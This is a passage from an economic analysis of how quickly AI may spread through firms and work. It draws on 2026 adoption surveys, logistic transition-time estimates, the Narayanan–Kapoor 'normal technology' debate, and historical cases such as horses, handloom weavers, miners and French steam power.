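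In June the bank had estimated that spending would total $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031, according to Axios' *Goldman bankers say the next AI boom is in the physical economy* (2026). If both estimates cover the same things, spending after 2027 would average less than $1.2 trillion a year, a third below the 2027 level. It is more likely that the estimates differ in scope or that the June one is out of date than that the bank expects a sharp slowdown.

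Higher spending doesn't by itself add computing capacity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that memory chips have become more expensive and that prices of some data-centre goods may rise further while demand exceeds production capacity. Part of the increase in spending therefore goes to higher prices rather than more computing. In July two Goldman fund managers expected shortages of computing power to get worse as models take on harder tasks, according to Goldman Sachs' *AI Investment Is Shifting as Inference, Enterprise Adoption Accelerate* (2026). Electricity may cause the longest delays, since a data centre needs a grid connection or its own generators, and utilities take years to build power stations and lines.

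AI companies can ease these shortages by improving their algorithms, an option canal builders didn't have. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a data centre could do nine times as much of the same work after two years with the same chips. But users move on to harder tasks that need more computing, so the shortage can persist even as the amount of useful work grows quickly.

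One data centre can serve thousands of firms, so a physical shortage limits total AI use. The shortage doesn't explain why some firms with access to a model get a lot out of it and others get almost nothing.

### Reorganizing the firm

Every firm has to make most of its organizational investment itself. It has to give the AI access to records that may be spread across several old systems, decide which steps people will still do, set up checks and train the staff. The cost per task depends heavily on the size of the firm. In the earlier example, AI saved $24.50 on each $50 task. If reorganizing costs $500,000, a firm with 10,000 such tasks a year recovers this in about two years, while a firm with 1,000 needs about twenty.

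The state of a firm's computer systems also matters. A Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 factories found that only 22.8% used any AI in 2021. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that adoption was associated with cloud computing and predictive analytics rather than with older on-premises systems. Even a factory with many computers may keep its data on systems poorly suited to AI.

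More recent figures show that the typical company spends little on AI, while a few spend much more. Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* (2026) reports that companies' median spending on AI rose from $5 per employee a month at the start of 2026 to $12 in July. At $50 an hour, $12 buys less than 15 minutes of a worker's time. Spending among the top tenth reached $650, or 13 hours. Only 11% of the companies in the S&P 500 share index put a number on productivity gains from a particular use of AI, and their earnings did not grow faster than other companies' by a statistically significant margin. This is weak evidence against AI's benefits, because many firms don't publish such numbers and a J-curve would delay the earnings, but it doesn't support claims that the gains have already arrived.

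Spending on reorganization also looks low compared with spending on hardware. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies about $280 billion of intangible investment related to AI in 2026. That is 40 cents for each dollar of the $700 billion in capital spending, compared with at least $1.70 for computers. But in May, according to Semafor, Goldman's economists described intangible spending as roughly equal to hardware spending, so estimates differ by more than a factor of two.

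The comparison with computers is also loose. Firms bought their own computers, whereas a few technology companies now build data centres ahead of demand and rent them out, partly to customers abroad. A low ratio could therefore mean that firms are neglecting reorganization, or only that the data centres were built first. Peng's direct comparison is more worrying because investment in redesigning work appears to be growing more slowly than it did in the 1990s, while investment in AI hardware is growing faster than investment in computer hardware did at the same stage.

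Staff may also resist. Lichtenberg cites an April 2026 survey in which 29% of knowledge workers admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, though the firms behind the survey sell AI or have other commercial interests in its adoption. Pressure to use AI can mislead managers. Semafor relayed a report that Amazon employees gave the company's AI agent unnecessary tasks to raise their usage scores. A forecaster who measured reorganization by usage would have counted those tasks as progress.

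### Whether AI can supply its own complements

An AI agent can help redesign the workplace that adopts it, which an electric motor could not do. It can write the software that connects two databases, draft a new procedure and teach it to staff. Staff can also use it through existing computers, phones and internet connections, much as the first cars used roads made for horses. If AI does a large part of its own installation, the lag seen with computers could greatly overstate the lag for AI.

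Peng's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this could save. Of the $1.70 invested alongside each dollar of computer hardware, about $1.13 paid for software and databases, which AI is good at producing. If AI cut that part by 80%, the total would fall to about $0.80. Reorganizing people's work would then make up about 70% of the total, up from a third. If the lag came from the reorganization, as it seems to have in the 1990s, AI would shorten the lag by less than it cut the cost.

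Learning to trust an AI can take time, however capable it is. Suppose an insurer will let AI settle claims alone only if it makes a serious error in fewer than one case in 1,000. To be 95% confident of that, the insurer has to check about 3,000 cases and find no serious errors. At 100 cases a month this takes two and a half years, and a new model may require a new test. The insurer could save most of that time by running the AI on old claims with known outcomes. That works less well for jobs in which the AI's decisions change what happens next, such as negotiating with a supplier, because old records don't show how the supplier would have responded to the AI.

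Firms also depend on tacit knowledge that experienced staff have never written down, such as which customer always pays late and which promises need a manager's approval. The best agent in the simulated office described earlier often broke rules of this kind. An agent that reads years of email could learn many of them, perhaps faster than a new employee, but some will emerge only after it has broken them. Firms also need to settle who pays for such mistakes, which may take insurers and courts years.

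AI will probably shorten the technical part of the delay a great deal and the organizational part somewhat. The delay should shrink most where the change is mostly software and a firm can test results quickly, as in programming. Hospitals and banks have more to lose from an unnoticed error, so their delay is likely to stay closer to the eight to twelve years seen with computers.

New firms may not have to wait as long. In the 1920s, manufacturers could design a new plant around unit drive, while owners of older plants still had shafts and belts that worked. A firm founded today can arrange its work around AI from the start because it has no old procedures to replace. If such firms take customers from established ones, the pace of adoption will depend more on how fast the new firms grow than on how fast existing offices reorganize.

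## Dating the spread of AI from present adoption

To place AI on the historical curve, a forecaster needs to know its present share, how fast that share is growing and the share at which growth will stop. Surveys can measure the first two. US adoption figures published in 2026 range from about 2% to 78% because some researchers count people, others firms and others hours. No survey can yet measure the final share, which can change the forecast more than the other two.

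### People and firms

The highest figures count everyone who uses AI at all, so a person who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as a programmer who runs agents all day. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming question about 5,000 American adults each quarter in their Real-Time Population Survey. In the second quarter of 2026, 61.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, up from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

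Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. This comparison makes AI's spread look more impressive than it is, because early computer owners had to buy an expensive machine, while most people who try a chatbot already own a phone and pay for a connection. Chatbots spread quickly partly because computers and the internet, which took longer to spread, were already in place.

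The longest record of AI use by firms comes from the Census Bureau, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau broadened its question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 17%. It had reached 24.6% by early October 2026, according to the bureau's figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). That change made little difference to the share, which was 25.0% at the start of November.

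Joining the first two series makes the change in wording look like growth. Each series alone implies a transition time of eight or nine years, but the joined series implies about six. Small movements within a series can also mislead. In September 2025 Apollo Global Management published a chart on which AI use by large firms appeared to be falling, but under the new wording, use by firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

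Surveys of firms also give different adoption rates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three from late 2025, which found that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labor force worked at a firm that used AI. Allen attributes much of the gap to weighting. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and large firms use AI more.

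Weighting probably explains less of the gap than Allen suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's survey answers by employment and gets 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. Most of the rest may come from who answers and what they count as use. The 78% figure comes from senior executives, who know more about their firms than many people who fill in the Census form but may also feel pressure to report using AI.

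Payment records avoid some of these problems. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in an index compiled by the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026. But the index covers only Ramp's customers and misses free tools and AI features built into other software.

In a Federal Reserve staff study mostly completed in June 2026, Carollo and colleagues review existing evidence on AI investment, revenue, adoption, prices and jobs. They conclude that adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The revenue of the companies that make AI models is nonetheless a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. A minority of heavy users can generate this much revenue, so revenue is a poor guide to how many firms have changed how they work.

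### Hours and tasks

Bick, Blandin and Deming also ask workers how much they use AI. According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of employed adults in the second quarter of 2026 had used it for work in the previous week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. The share of work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share of hours it saved them rose from 1.6% to 2.2%.

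Other surveys of workers broadly agree. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* found in August 2026 that 32% of employees used AI at least a few times a week and 16% used it daily. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but between 8% and 17% in most other industries. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that a survey by Hartley and colleagues found a recent fall in use at work.

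If weekly users work average hours, dividing assisted hours by the number of users implies that they used AI for about 15% of their working time in 2024 and 16% in 2026. About three-quarters of the growth in assisted hours came from new users and a quarter from heavier use. The time saved per assisted hour did not rise, although the models had improved greatly. It was about 23 minutes in 2024 and 21 in 2026. Newer users may be less skilled or have jobs that suit AI less well, or workers may be bad at estimating the time they save.

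Hours saved is the measure closest to substitution, though a worker may spend an hour saved on one report polishing another. The savings are also small for most users. In the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 56% of workers who had used AI in the past week reported saving two hours or less, and 30% reported saving three or more. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that the executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, though 69% of their firms used it.

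None of these surveys counts the tasks that AI completes alone. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) come closest in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI to help with. No task had more than 70% of its workers using AI. Fewer than 3% of tasks had at least half of their workers using it, according to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the results, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

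Present adoption mostly consists of AI helping workers rather than replacing them. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* cites the Census working paper's finding that two-thirds of firms using AI mainly used it to augment workers' tasks. OpenAI's success rates for its agents cover only selected tasks, so they can't be used to estimate the share of all paid mental work that AI does unaided. That share is probably still small, given that AI saves only 2.2% of work hours, but this figure comes from a survey of workers, which could miss work that a firm hands to AI without involving any employee.

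AI companies' chat logs are useful for studying what users do with AI, but they can't show what share of workers or work it has reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each sorted samples of users' chats into work tasks. Bick and colleagues compared the three datasets with one another and with their own survey, and found no correlation above 0.4 between any two of the four. More than 15% of the OpenAI chats fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. The sorting software usually has no information about the user's occupation, so it may classify a lawyer's work on a contract as editing. Chat logs also leave out everyone who doesn't use the product.

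The shares of people, firms and workers using AI are stocks. Hours are technically a flow, but a survey covering all the hours worked in a week can serve as a measure of the stock. Grubler and colleagues accept a country's yearly coal use as a stand-in for its boilers and furnaces for the same reason.

### From growth to a date

Because the log-odds rise at a constant rate on a logistic curve, two measurements of the share are enough to calculate the transition time Δt. Suppose AI's share of some kind of work rises from 5% to 15% in two years and will eventually reach 100%. The odds rise from 1:19 to 3:17, so the log-odds rise by 1.21, or 0.605 a year. Δt is therefore 4.39 ÷ 0.605, or about 7 years. The log-odds are now −1.73 and will be zero when the share reaches 50%, which will take 1.73 ÷ 0.605, or about 3 more years.

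The same calculation for the survey figures, again assuming a final share of 100%, gives these results:

| What the survey counts | Latest share | Δt | Reaches 50% in | Measures substitution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 61.8% | 11 years | Already passed | No |
| Firms that use AI | 24.6% | 9 years | 2028 | No |
| Workers who use it weekly | 39.2% | 16 years | 2027 | No |
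| Work hours assisted | 6.3% | 17 years | 2036 | No |
| Work hours saved | 2.2% | 24 years | 2046 | Approximately |

A forecaster can therefore use a single survey to date the halfway point of "AI adoption" to either next year or the middle of the century, and the difference has little to do with optimism about the technology.

The last row is also the least reliable. The savings hardly changed between the third quarter of 2024 and early 2025. Using the quarterly figures in FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026 instead reduces Δt from 24 years to 15 and moves the halfway date from 2046 to 2039. Longer records are steadier, but they don't always imply a slower transition. Gallup's figure for use several times a week was 11% in mid-2023, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job*.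 Its rise to 32% by August 2026 implies a Δt of about 11 years, compared with 16 for weekly use in the Real-Time Population Survey.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

All these dates are based on AI eventually reaching a 100% share. Suppose the ceiling in the 5%-to-15% example is 40%, because the rest of the work requires manual work, a licence or a human presence. AI has then gone from 12.5% to 37.5% of its ceiling, which gives a Δt of about 6 years. It reaches half its ceiling, a 20% share, within a year, but never reaches a 50% share.

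| Time | Share if the ceiling is 100% | Share if the ceiling is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| One year ago | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| Now | 15% | 15% |
| In one year | 24% | 22% |
| In three years | 52% | 34% |
| In five years | 78% | 38% |

An extra survey a year ago would not have helped, since few surveys are precise enough to distinguish 8.8% from 9.1%. Even next year's gap of two points is much smaller than the jump the Census Bureau caused by rewording a question. The forecast will have lost much of its value by the time the curves clearly separate.

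A logistic curve far below its ceiling is almost exponential. The share is then roughly *K*e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)), where *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the growth rate and *t*₀ is the year of the halfway point. Doubling *K* and moving *t*₀ later by 0.69/*r* years leaves the early curve unchanged. Early data can therefore determine the growth rate, but they fit a low ceiling that AI will reach soon just as well as a high one that it will reach later.

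A forecaster has to look elsewhere for the ceiling, and one possible source is what firms expect. In mid-2026, executives in seven countries expected that, on net, only 4% of firms would start using AI over the next three years, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Firms in most of those countries even forecast a fall in their use of generative AI. Short-range expectations have been fairly accurate. About 9% of American firms said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and Allen found that actual use by the end of June was in line with this. Nobody has tested the three-year forecasts, though, and they concern only whether a firm uses AI at all, so they would not count a firm that went from one hour of use a week to forty.

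The ceiling can also move. A forecast based on the few jobs that early tractors could do would have set it far too low. Models now improve within months, so the safest course is to run the forecast with several ceilings and state what AI would need to be able to do to reach each one.

### AI's place on the ladder

An assistant that runs in a browser belongs in the fastest category of Grubler and colleagues' ranking of transition times, about 12 years, because workers can use it on the computers and in the jobs they already have. The survey results fit this, with a Δt of 9 to 16 years for firms and weekly users.

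Delegating a whole piece of work to AI is more like upgrading the track, which took about 26 years. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Federal Reserve note, points out that moving from an isolated task to a complete workflow requires reliable and often costly integration into each firm's systems. The transition times of 15 to 24 years for hours assisted and saved lie between the bottom two rungs, about where a mixture of light help and delegated work should fall.

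Replacing whole jobs changes a system, because someone has to decide who answers for mistakes, how beginners will learn a trade once AI does their work, and what clients should pay for. The closest historical comparison is the building of a new network, which took 37 to 54 years. AI can probably replace whole jobs faster than that, since much of the network it needs is software that it can help write. A Δt of 25 to 40 years is a reasonable starting point, but it is based on a few railways, so a forecaster should readily abandon it when better evidence arrives.

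Research by Bick and colleagues suggests that hours of AI use will grow faster than they have so far. They found that workers who had used AI for longer used it for more of their tasks, and that people whose main tasks suited AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks too. Workers seem to need to learn to use AI only once, and can then apply it to other tasks. If so, the many people who started in 2025 and 2026 have yet to extend it to most of their work.

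### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay "AI as Normal Technology", and again in their newsletter of the same name, that AI will change the economy slowly however fast the models improve. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity, and they expect profound effects. In slides based on the essay and sharing its title, Narayanan writes that these effects will unfold "over decades".

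They divide the path from a model to its effects into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Developers improve a model's abilities, someone builds a product on it, users learn what the product is good for, and organizations and laws adapt. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool throughout their work is diffusion. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. The last stage is the least predictable because it often requires many parties to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks of the delay.

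Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest evidence that AI is spreading slowly comes from decisions with serious consequences. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also argued that counting users exaggerates AI's spread, because 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

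The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar timescale with a different argument. In Conversable Economist's (2026) summary, the steps that AI can't speed up will hold back those it can, so changes across the economy will take a few decades even if AI keeps improving rapidly.

### The replies

The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious institutions, while the boldest adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis predictor, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Because a chatbot works in ordinary language, people can consult it as a lawyer consults a paralegal, without an installation project.

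This is a good answer about access but a weaker one about substitution. The reply also cites a survey in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. Taken literally, that is a Δt of 1.6 years, faster than tin cans spread through American brewing. But lawyers plainly did not hand over most of their work in that year; they started using AI for some tasks. Similarly, a doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan has still written the plan.

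A stronger objection is that AI improves while it spreads. Steam engines hardly improved between 1800 and about 1840, so a mill owner who turned one down in 1805 had little reason to reconsider for decades. A firm that rejected an AI agent in March 2026 could find by October that OpenAI's estimate of the agent's success rate had doubled. Because AI is software, every customer can also have the better version on the day of its release, whereas a mill owner had to buy a new engine to get a better one. The tractor is a closer precedent here than Watt's engine, because it improved greatly as it spread and sold faster as a result.

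So far, AI use at work has grown much more slowly than AI capabilities. METR's time horizon doubled several times between 2024 and 2026, while the share of work hours assisted by AI rose by about half. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but only for a period when AI still failed too often to work alone. Gains in reliability can have little effect on adoption until checking AI's work takes less effort than doing the work, and a large effect after that.

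The AI Futures Project also rejects hours as the right measure. Its argument depends mainly on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, and it expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years of when the reply was written. A laboratory that automates its own research could change the world before the average office has reorganized its work. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the obstacles to deployment lie outside the AI, so self-improvement would not remove them. National adoption surveys are of almost no use in settling that part of the dispute.

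### Observations that would separate the views

Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis is about deployment, so a disappointing or brilliant model shouldn't change anyone's mind about it. Tests of the thesis therefore have to be about deployment.

The most useful measure is the share of work hours assisted by AI. If Δt stays at 17 years, the share will be about 10% in spring 2028. If Δt is actually 30 years, the share will be 8%, which a survey could barely distinguish from 10%. But if better models have cut Δt to 7 years, the share will be 19%, and the case that the transition will take decades will be much weaker. Hours saved per assisted hour should also rise if people are delegating work instead of getting help with it. A jump in assisted hours without a rise in the time saved per assisted hour would mean only that more people are using chatbots while they work.

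The timing of any acceleration also helps identify what was limiting adoption. If use within an occupation rises soon after each better model appears, the models' failures were the main obstacle. If it rises steadily regardless of new models, people and firms were learning to use AI at their own pace, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Bick and colleagues' survey can distinguish these two patterns because it tracks the same tasks each quarter and measures how many of the people doing each task use AI.

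The hardest test is adoption in hospitals, courts and banks, since rapid growth in programming would surprise neither side. If hospitals let AI make routine treatment decisions without a doctor's review within a few years of its proving reliable, the speed limits are much looser than Narayanan and Kapoor think. If AI has been demonstrably better than the staff for a decade and still only advises them, the limits are real, and a forecaster should base estimates of its spread in such fields on how quickly institutions change.

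## Reading what coal and oil did to jobs and wages

A forecaster who has estimated when AI will spread still has to work out what will happen to the people who do the work now. The coal and oil transitions offer several precedents, with different outcomes. Horses lost nearly all their work, while the number of miners grew for more than a century. Handloom weavers did very well for a couple of decades, then fell into poverty. Much depended on whether the new machines still required a group's labor, and for how long.

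### Horses and mules

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960, according to Olmstead and Rhode. The number of animals in towns and mines declined earlier. Horses off the farm fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

The number of horses and mules on farms fell by a similar amount each year, on average, in three periods between 1920 and 1958, at about 550,000 to 670,000 animals. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reports declines of 44% between 1920 and 1940, 46% in the 1940s and 57% from 1950 to 1958. The percentages rose because similar annual losses were a growing share of a shrinking total.

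Horses and mules lost most of their work on farms before they disappeared from them. In 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked their horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days. That year, the number slaughtered for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, equalled almost half of the decline in the horse and mule population.

Total pulling power on American farms rose from 19.5 million horsepower in 1910 to 89.3 million in 1960, but this growth did not help horses because tractors supplied all of it. Lower horse prices did not help much either, since each horse still needed about three acres of cropland a year for feed.

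People who didn't compete with tractors also lost money. In 1915 American farmers used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules, including 14 million acres for animals that worked off the farm. By 1960 they needed only 5 million acres. Olmstead and Rhode think the resulting fall in crop and livestock prices added to farmers' troubles between the wars. A farmer who sold oats to city stables could lose customers to motor trucks even where no machines did farm work.

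### Handloom weavers

Making cotton cloth involves spinning raw cotton into yarn and then weaving the yarn. Machines took over spinning decades before they took over weaving. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how this affected the weavers. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century and about 300 hours by 1795. Weavers were needed for all the cheap yarn, and until at least 1806 almost all British weavers worked on handlooms, mostly at home.

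Weaving boomed as a result. Figures in Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, put the number of handloom weavers at 37,000 in 1780 and their weekly pay at 75 old pence in 1770 and 276 in 1805. (There were 240 old pence, written *d*, in a pound.) Then their pay collapsed:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Weekly pay | Power looms in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240d | Very few |
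| 1820 | 240,000 | 99d | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | 200,000–250,000 | 75d | At least 100,000 |

The trade had 56,000 more weavers in 1820 than in 1806, but their pay had more than halved in real terms, so a forecaster who counted only jobs would have wrongly thought the trade was healthy. Around 1800 a weaver's weekly earnings bought about 281 pounds of food, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. By 1818–25 they bought about 103 pounds. Pay in the cotton factories stayed at a little over 120d throughout.

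These figures are rough. Merchants paid by the piece, so earnings varied with how hard each person worked, and some of the evidence comes from inquiries that the weavers had asked for. But witnesses with no sympathy for the weavers described the same fall.

The power loom probably did not cause all of the handloom weavers' decline. If each of the 14,150 power looms in 1820 did the work of three handlooms, together they would have replaced about 42,000 weavers, fewer than had joined the trade since 1806. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so the boom drew in people who went on competing with one another after it ended. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the machines, which were clearly decisive after 1820. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could do up to 15 times as much as a weaver at home. Only 43,000 handloom weavers were left in 1850.

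Many weavers stayed in the trade because they had few other jobs to go to. The spinning mills already used machines, and weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820. Factory owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Weavers also valued choosing their own hours and working with their families, and some accepted very low pay to avoid the factory.

The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. In 1821 he withdrew that view in a new chapter of his main book. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind, though the evidence is circumstantial.

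They explain the weavers' losses by distinguishing average from marginal productivity. Average productivity is output divided by the number of workers. Marginal productivity is what one more worker would add, and it determines how much an employer is willing to pay. Suppose ten weavers make 100 pieces of cloth a week, and then two people minding machines make 200. Output per worker rises from 10 pieces to 100, but once every machine has someone to mind it, a third person would add almost nothing.

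Wages can still rise after automation if the product becomes so much cheaper that employers need more people for the remaining steps, as happened when spinning machines created work for weavers. They can also rise if related industries expand, or if the technology creates new tasks for people, as the railways did from the 1830s. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that even then, workers may gain little if they have no bargaining power, and British workers in the early nineteenth century had very little of it.

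### Coal miners

Steam engines pumped water out of deep pits and burned the coal that miners dug. The number of miners a country needs is the amount of coal it digs divided by the amount each miner digs. Miners still cut most coal by hand through the nineteenth century, so growing demand for coal created more mining jobs.

Later, many of coal's customers switched to oil and gas, and machines for cutting and loading raised the output of each miner. Both changes reduced the need for miners. If demand for coal grows by 3% a year and output per miner by 1%, employment grows by about 2%. If demand then stops growing and machines raise output per miner by 4% a year, employment falls by nearly 4% a year, even though the country burns as much coal as before.

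Growth in mining jobs did not guarantee better pay. Acemoglu and Johnson report that miners in Northumberland earned just under three shillings a day in 1800–02 and more than three in 1813–14, but by 1822 their pay had fallen back to the 1800 level or below. Mine owners could recruit more people cheaply, including women and children. Deciding that an occupation is like coal rather than like a horse therefore tells a forecaster something about its number of jobs, but much less about its wages.

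### Farm workers

By 1960, tractors were saving at least 3.44 billion hours of work a year on American farms. Olmstead and Rhode equate this with about 1.7 million full-time workers, or 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Part of the saving came from no longer having to look after draft animals, which accounted for 760 million of the 1.7 billion hours that tractors were saving each year by 1944.

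Most of the fall in the farm population came after 1940, when farm people, unlike the weavers, had other jobs to go to. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* describes how many of them moved to the growing cities after the Second World War, while millions of others stayed in the countryside and took jobs outside farming. Farm wages rose steeply during the 1940s even as workers left, which suggests that better jobs drew people away at least as much as tractors pushed them out.

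The change was also slow enough that much of it could happen through farmers' children choosing other work, which is easier than changing trades at fifty. About 42% of Americans lived on farms in 1900, 15% in the middle of the century and under 2% by 2000.

Some people had a much harder time. The mechanical cotton picker, which depended on tractor power, moved cotton growing westward and led many people to leave the Deep South. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that without the tractor, the country would have had at least 956,000 more farms in 1960. White estimates that the country would also have been almost 10% poorer in 1955, but that is a national average, and families who lost a farm did not necessarily share the gain.

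### Steam and jobs in France

Horses and handloom weavers are famous partly because they did so badly, so they may not be typical. In *The Effect of Mechanisation on Labour*, Ridolfi, Salvo and Weisdorf (2023) studied the effect of steam across French industry. They compared 2,614 local industries that appear in both of the country's first two industrial censuses, from the 1840s and 1860s. A local industry means one type of production in one district, such as the wool mills around a particular town. The proportion using steam rose from about 18% to 36% between the censuses.

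Simply comparing industries with and without steam could mislead, because growing businesses are more likely to buy engines. Ridolfi and colleagues therefore used mills' distances from coal deposits and from Fresnes-sur-Escaut, where France's first commercial steam engine began pumping in 1732. Mills near coal could run an engine more cheaply, and mills near Fresnes could more easily find people who understood engines. If those distances affected jobs and wages only by making mills more likely to use steam, they can be used to isolate steam's effect.

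By this method, employment grew 122% more in industries that adopted steam between the censuses than in those that did not. Men's wages grew 20% more, women's 31% and children's 24%. Revenue grew 147% more, and workers' share of it did not change significantly. Employers also did not significantly increase the proportion of women and children, as they would have if they were using engines to replace men with cheaper workers.

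An iron foundry near Besançon shows how steam could create jobs. Its owner wanted more water power from the river Doubs, but in 1835 the authorities refused because his plan would have made the river too shallow for boats. He installed two steam engines instead and hired eight more blacksmiths, a foreman and a mechanic. The engines let the foundry expand and didn't replace any of the blacksmiths' work.

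The study's weak point is its assumption about distance. Cheap coal also provides cheap heat, so industries near a coalfield might have grown faster even without steam engines. Ridolfi and colleagues allowed for many other local differences, including railways, banks and literacy, but could not rule this out entirely. *Labour-Friendly Steam Power* (Ridolfi, Salvo and Weisdorf, 2026), a new version of the study, instead isolates the effect by using how well steam suited each type of industry and how much local producers could save by switching from water to steam. It again finds more jobs and higher pay. This makes the direction of the result more convincing, though both versions rely on the same two censuses.

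### Steam and skills in England

In a VoxEU article, Alexandra de Pleijt, Alessandro Nuvolari and Jacob Weisdorf examine whether early steam engines made English workers more or less skilled. They sorted 2.6 million male workers of the early nineteenth century into four skill levels by occupation, and compared counties with many steam engines per person in 1800 with counties that had few.

Here too, prosperous counties might have bought more engines, so the researchers used the amount of coal-bearing rock under each county to estimate the engines' effect. The rock predated the engines and was unrelated to how developed or educated a county had been before industrialization. They found that going from no engines to one for every 2,500 people, the level in the industrial West Riding of Yorkshire, reduced the share of unskilled workers by 13 percentage points. Counties with more engines also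 had more engineers, wrights and machine makers.

Steam had either no significant effect or a negative one on primary schools per person, enrolment and literacy. Workers seem to have learned their new skills on the job. The researchers suggest that many were former farm labourers who moved up into skilled industrial work, which would be the opposite of what happened to the weavers.

Coal-bearing rock, like distance from a coalfield in France, could have affected jobs in other ways, for example by giving metalworkers cheap fuel. Occupational titles also describe people's work but not their pay. A handloom weaver had the same title in 1820 as in 1806, but earned less than half as much.

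### How adopters can gain while displaced trades lose

The French results are consistent with the weavers' history, partly because the two machines did different things. Steam engines mostly replaced or supplemented water wheels, and owners then needed more workers to use the extra power, whereas power looms took over the weavers' own task. Forecasters should therefore check what a machine replaced before using its effect on jobs as a precedent.

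The French study also leaves out some of the people steam was most likely to hurt. The first census lists 3,839 local industries, but the comparison omits 1,225 of them, almost a third, because they do not appear in the second census. Some may have closed for reasons unrelated to steam. But if a steam-powered mill put the last workshop of its kind in another district out of business, the results do not include those workers' losses.

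Competition can distort the comparison even when both industries survive. Suppose two towns each have 100 cloth workers, and one adopts steam. The town with steam takes customers from the other and grows to 150 workers, while the other shrinks to 50. A study comparing them would find a large employment gain from steam, because one town now has three times as many workers as the other, even though total employment is still 200.

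Censuses also count jobs without tracking individual workers. If a mill dismisses 50 older craftsmen and hires 100 young machine minders, employment doubles, but the craftsmen may never work at their trade again. To measure their losses, researchers would have to follow the same people from job to job, or at least study the mill's whole market. The same problem affects any finding that firms using AI hire more people than firms that don't.

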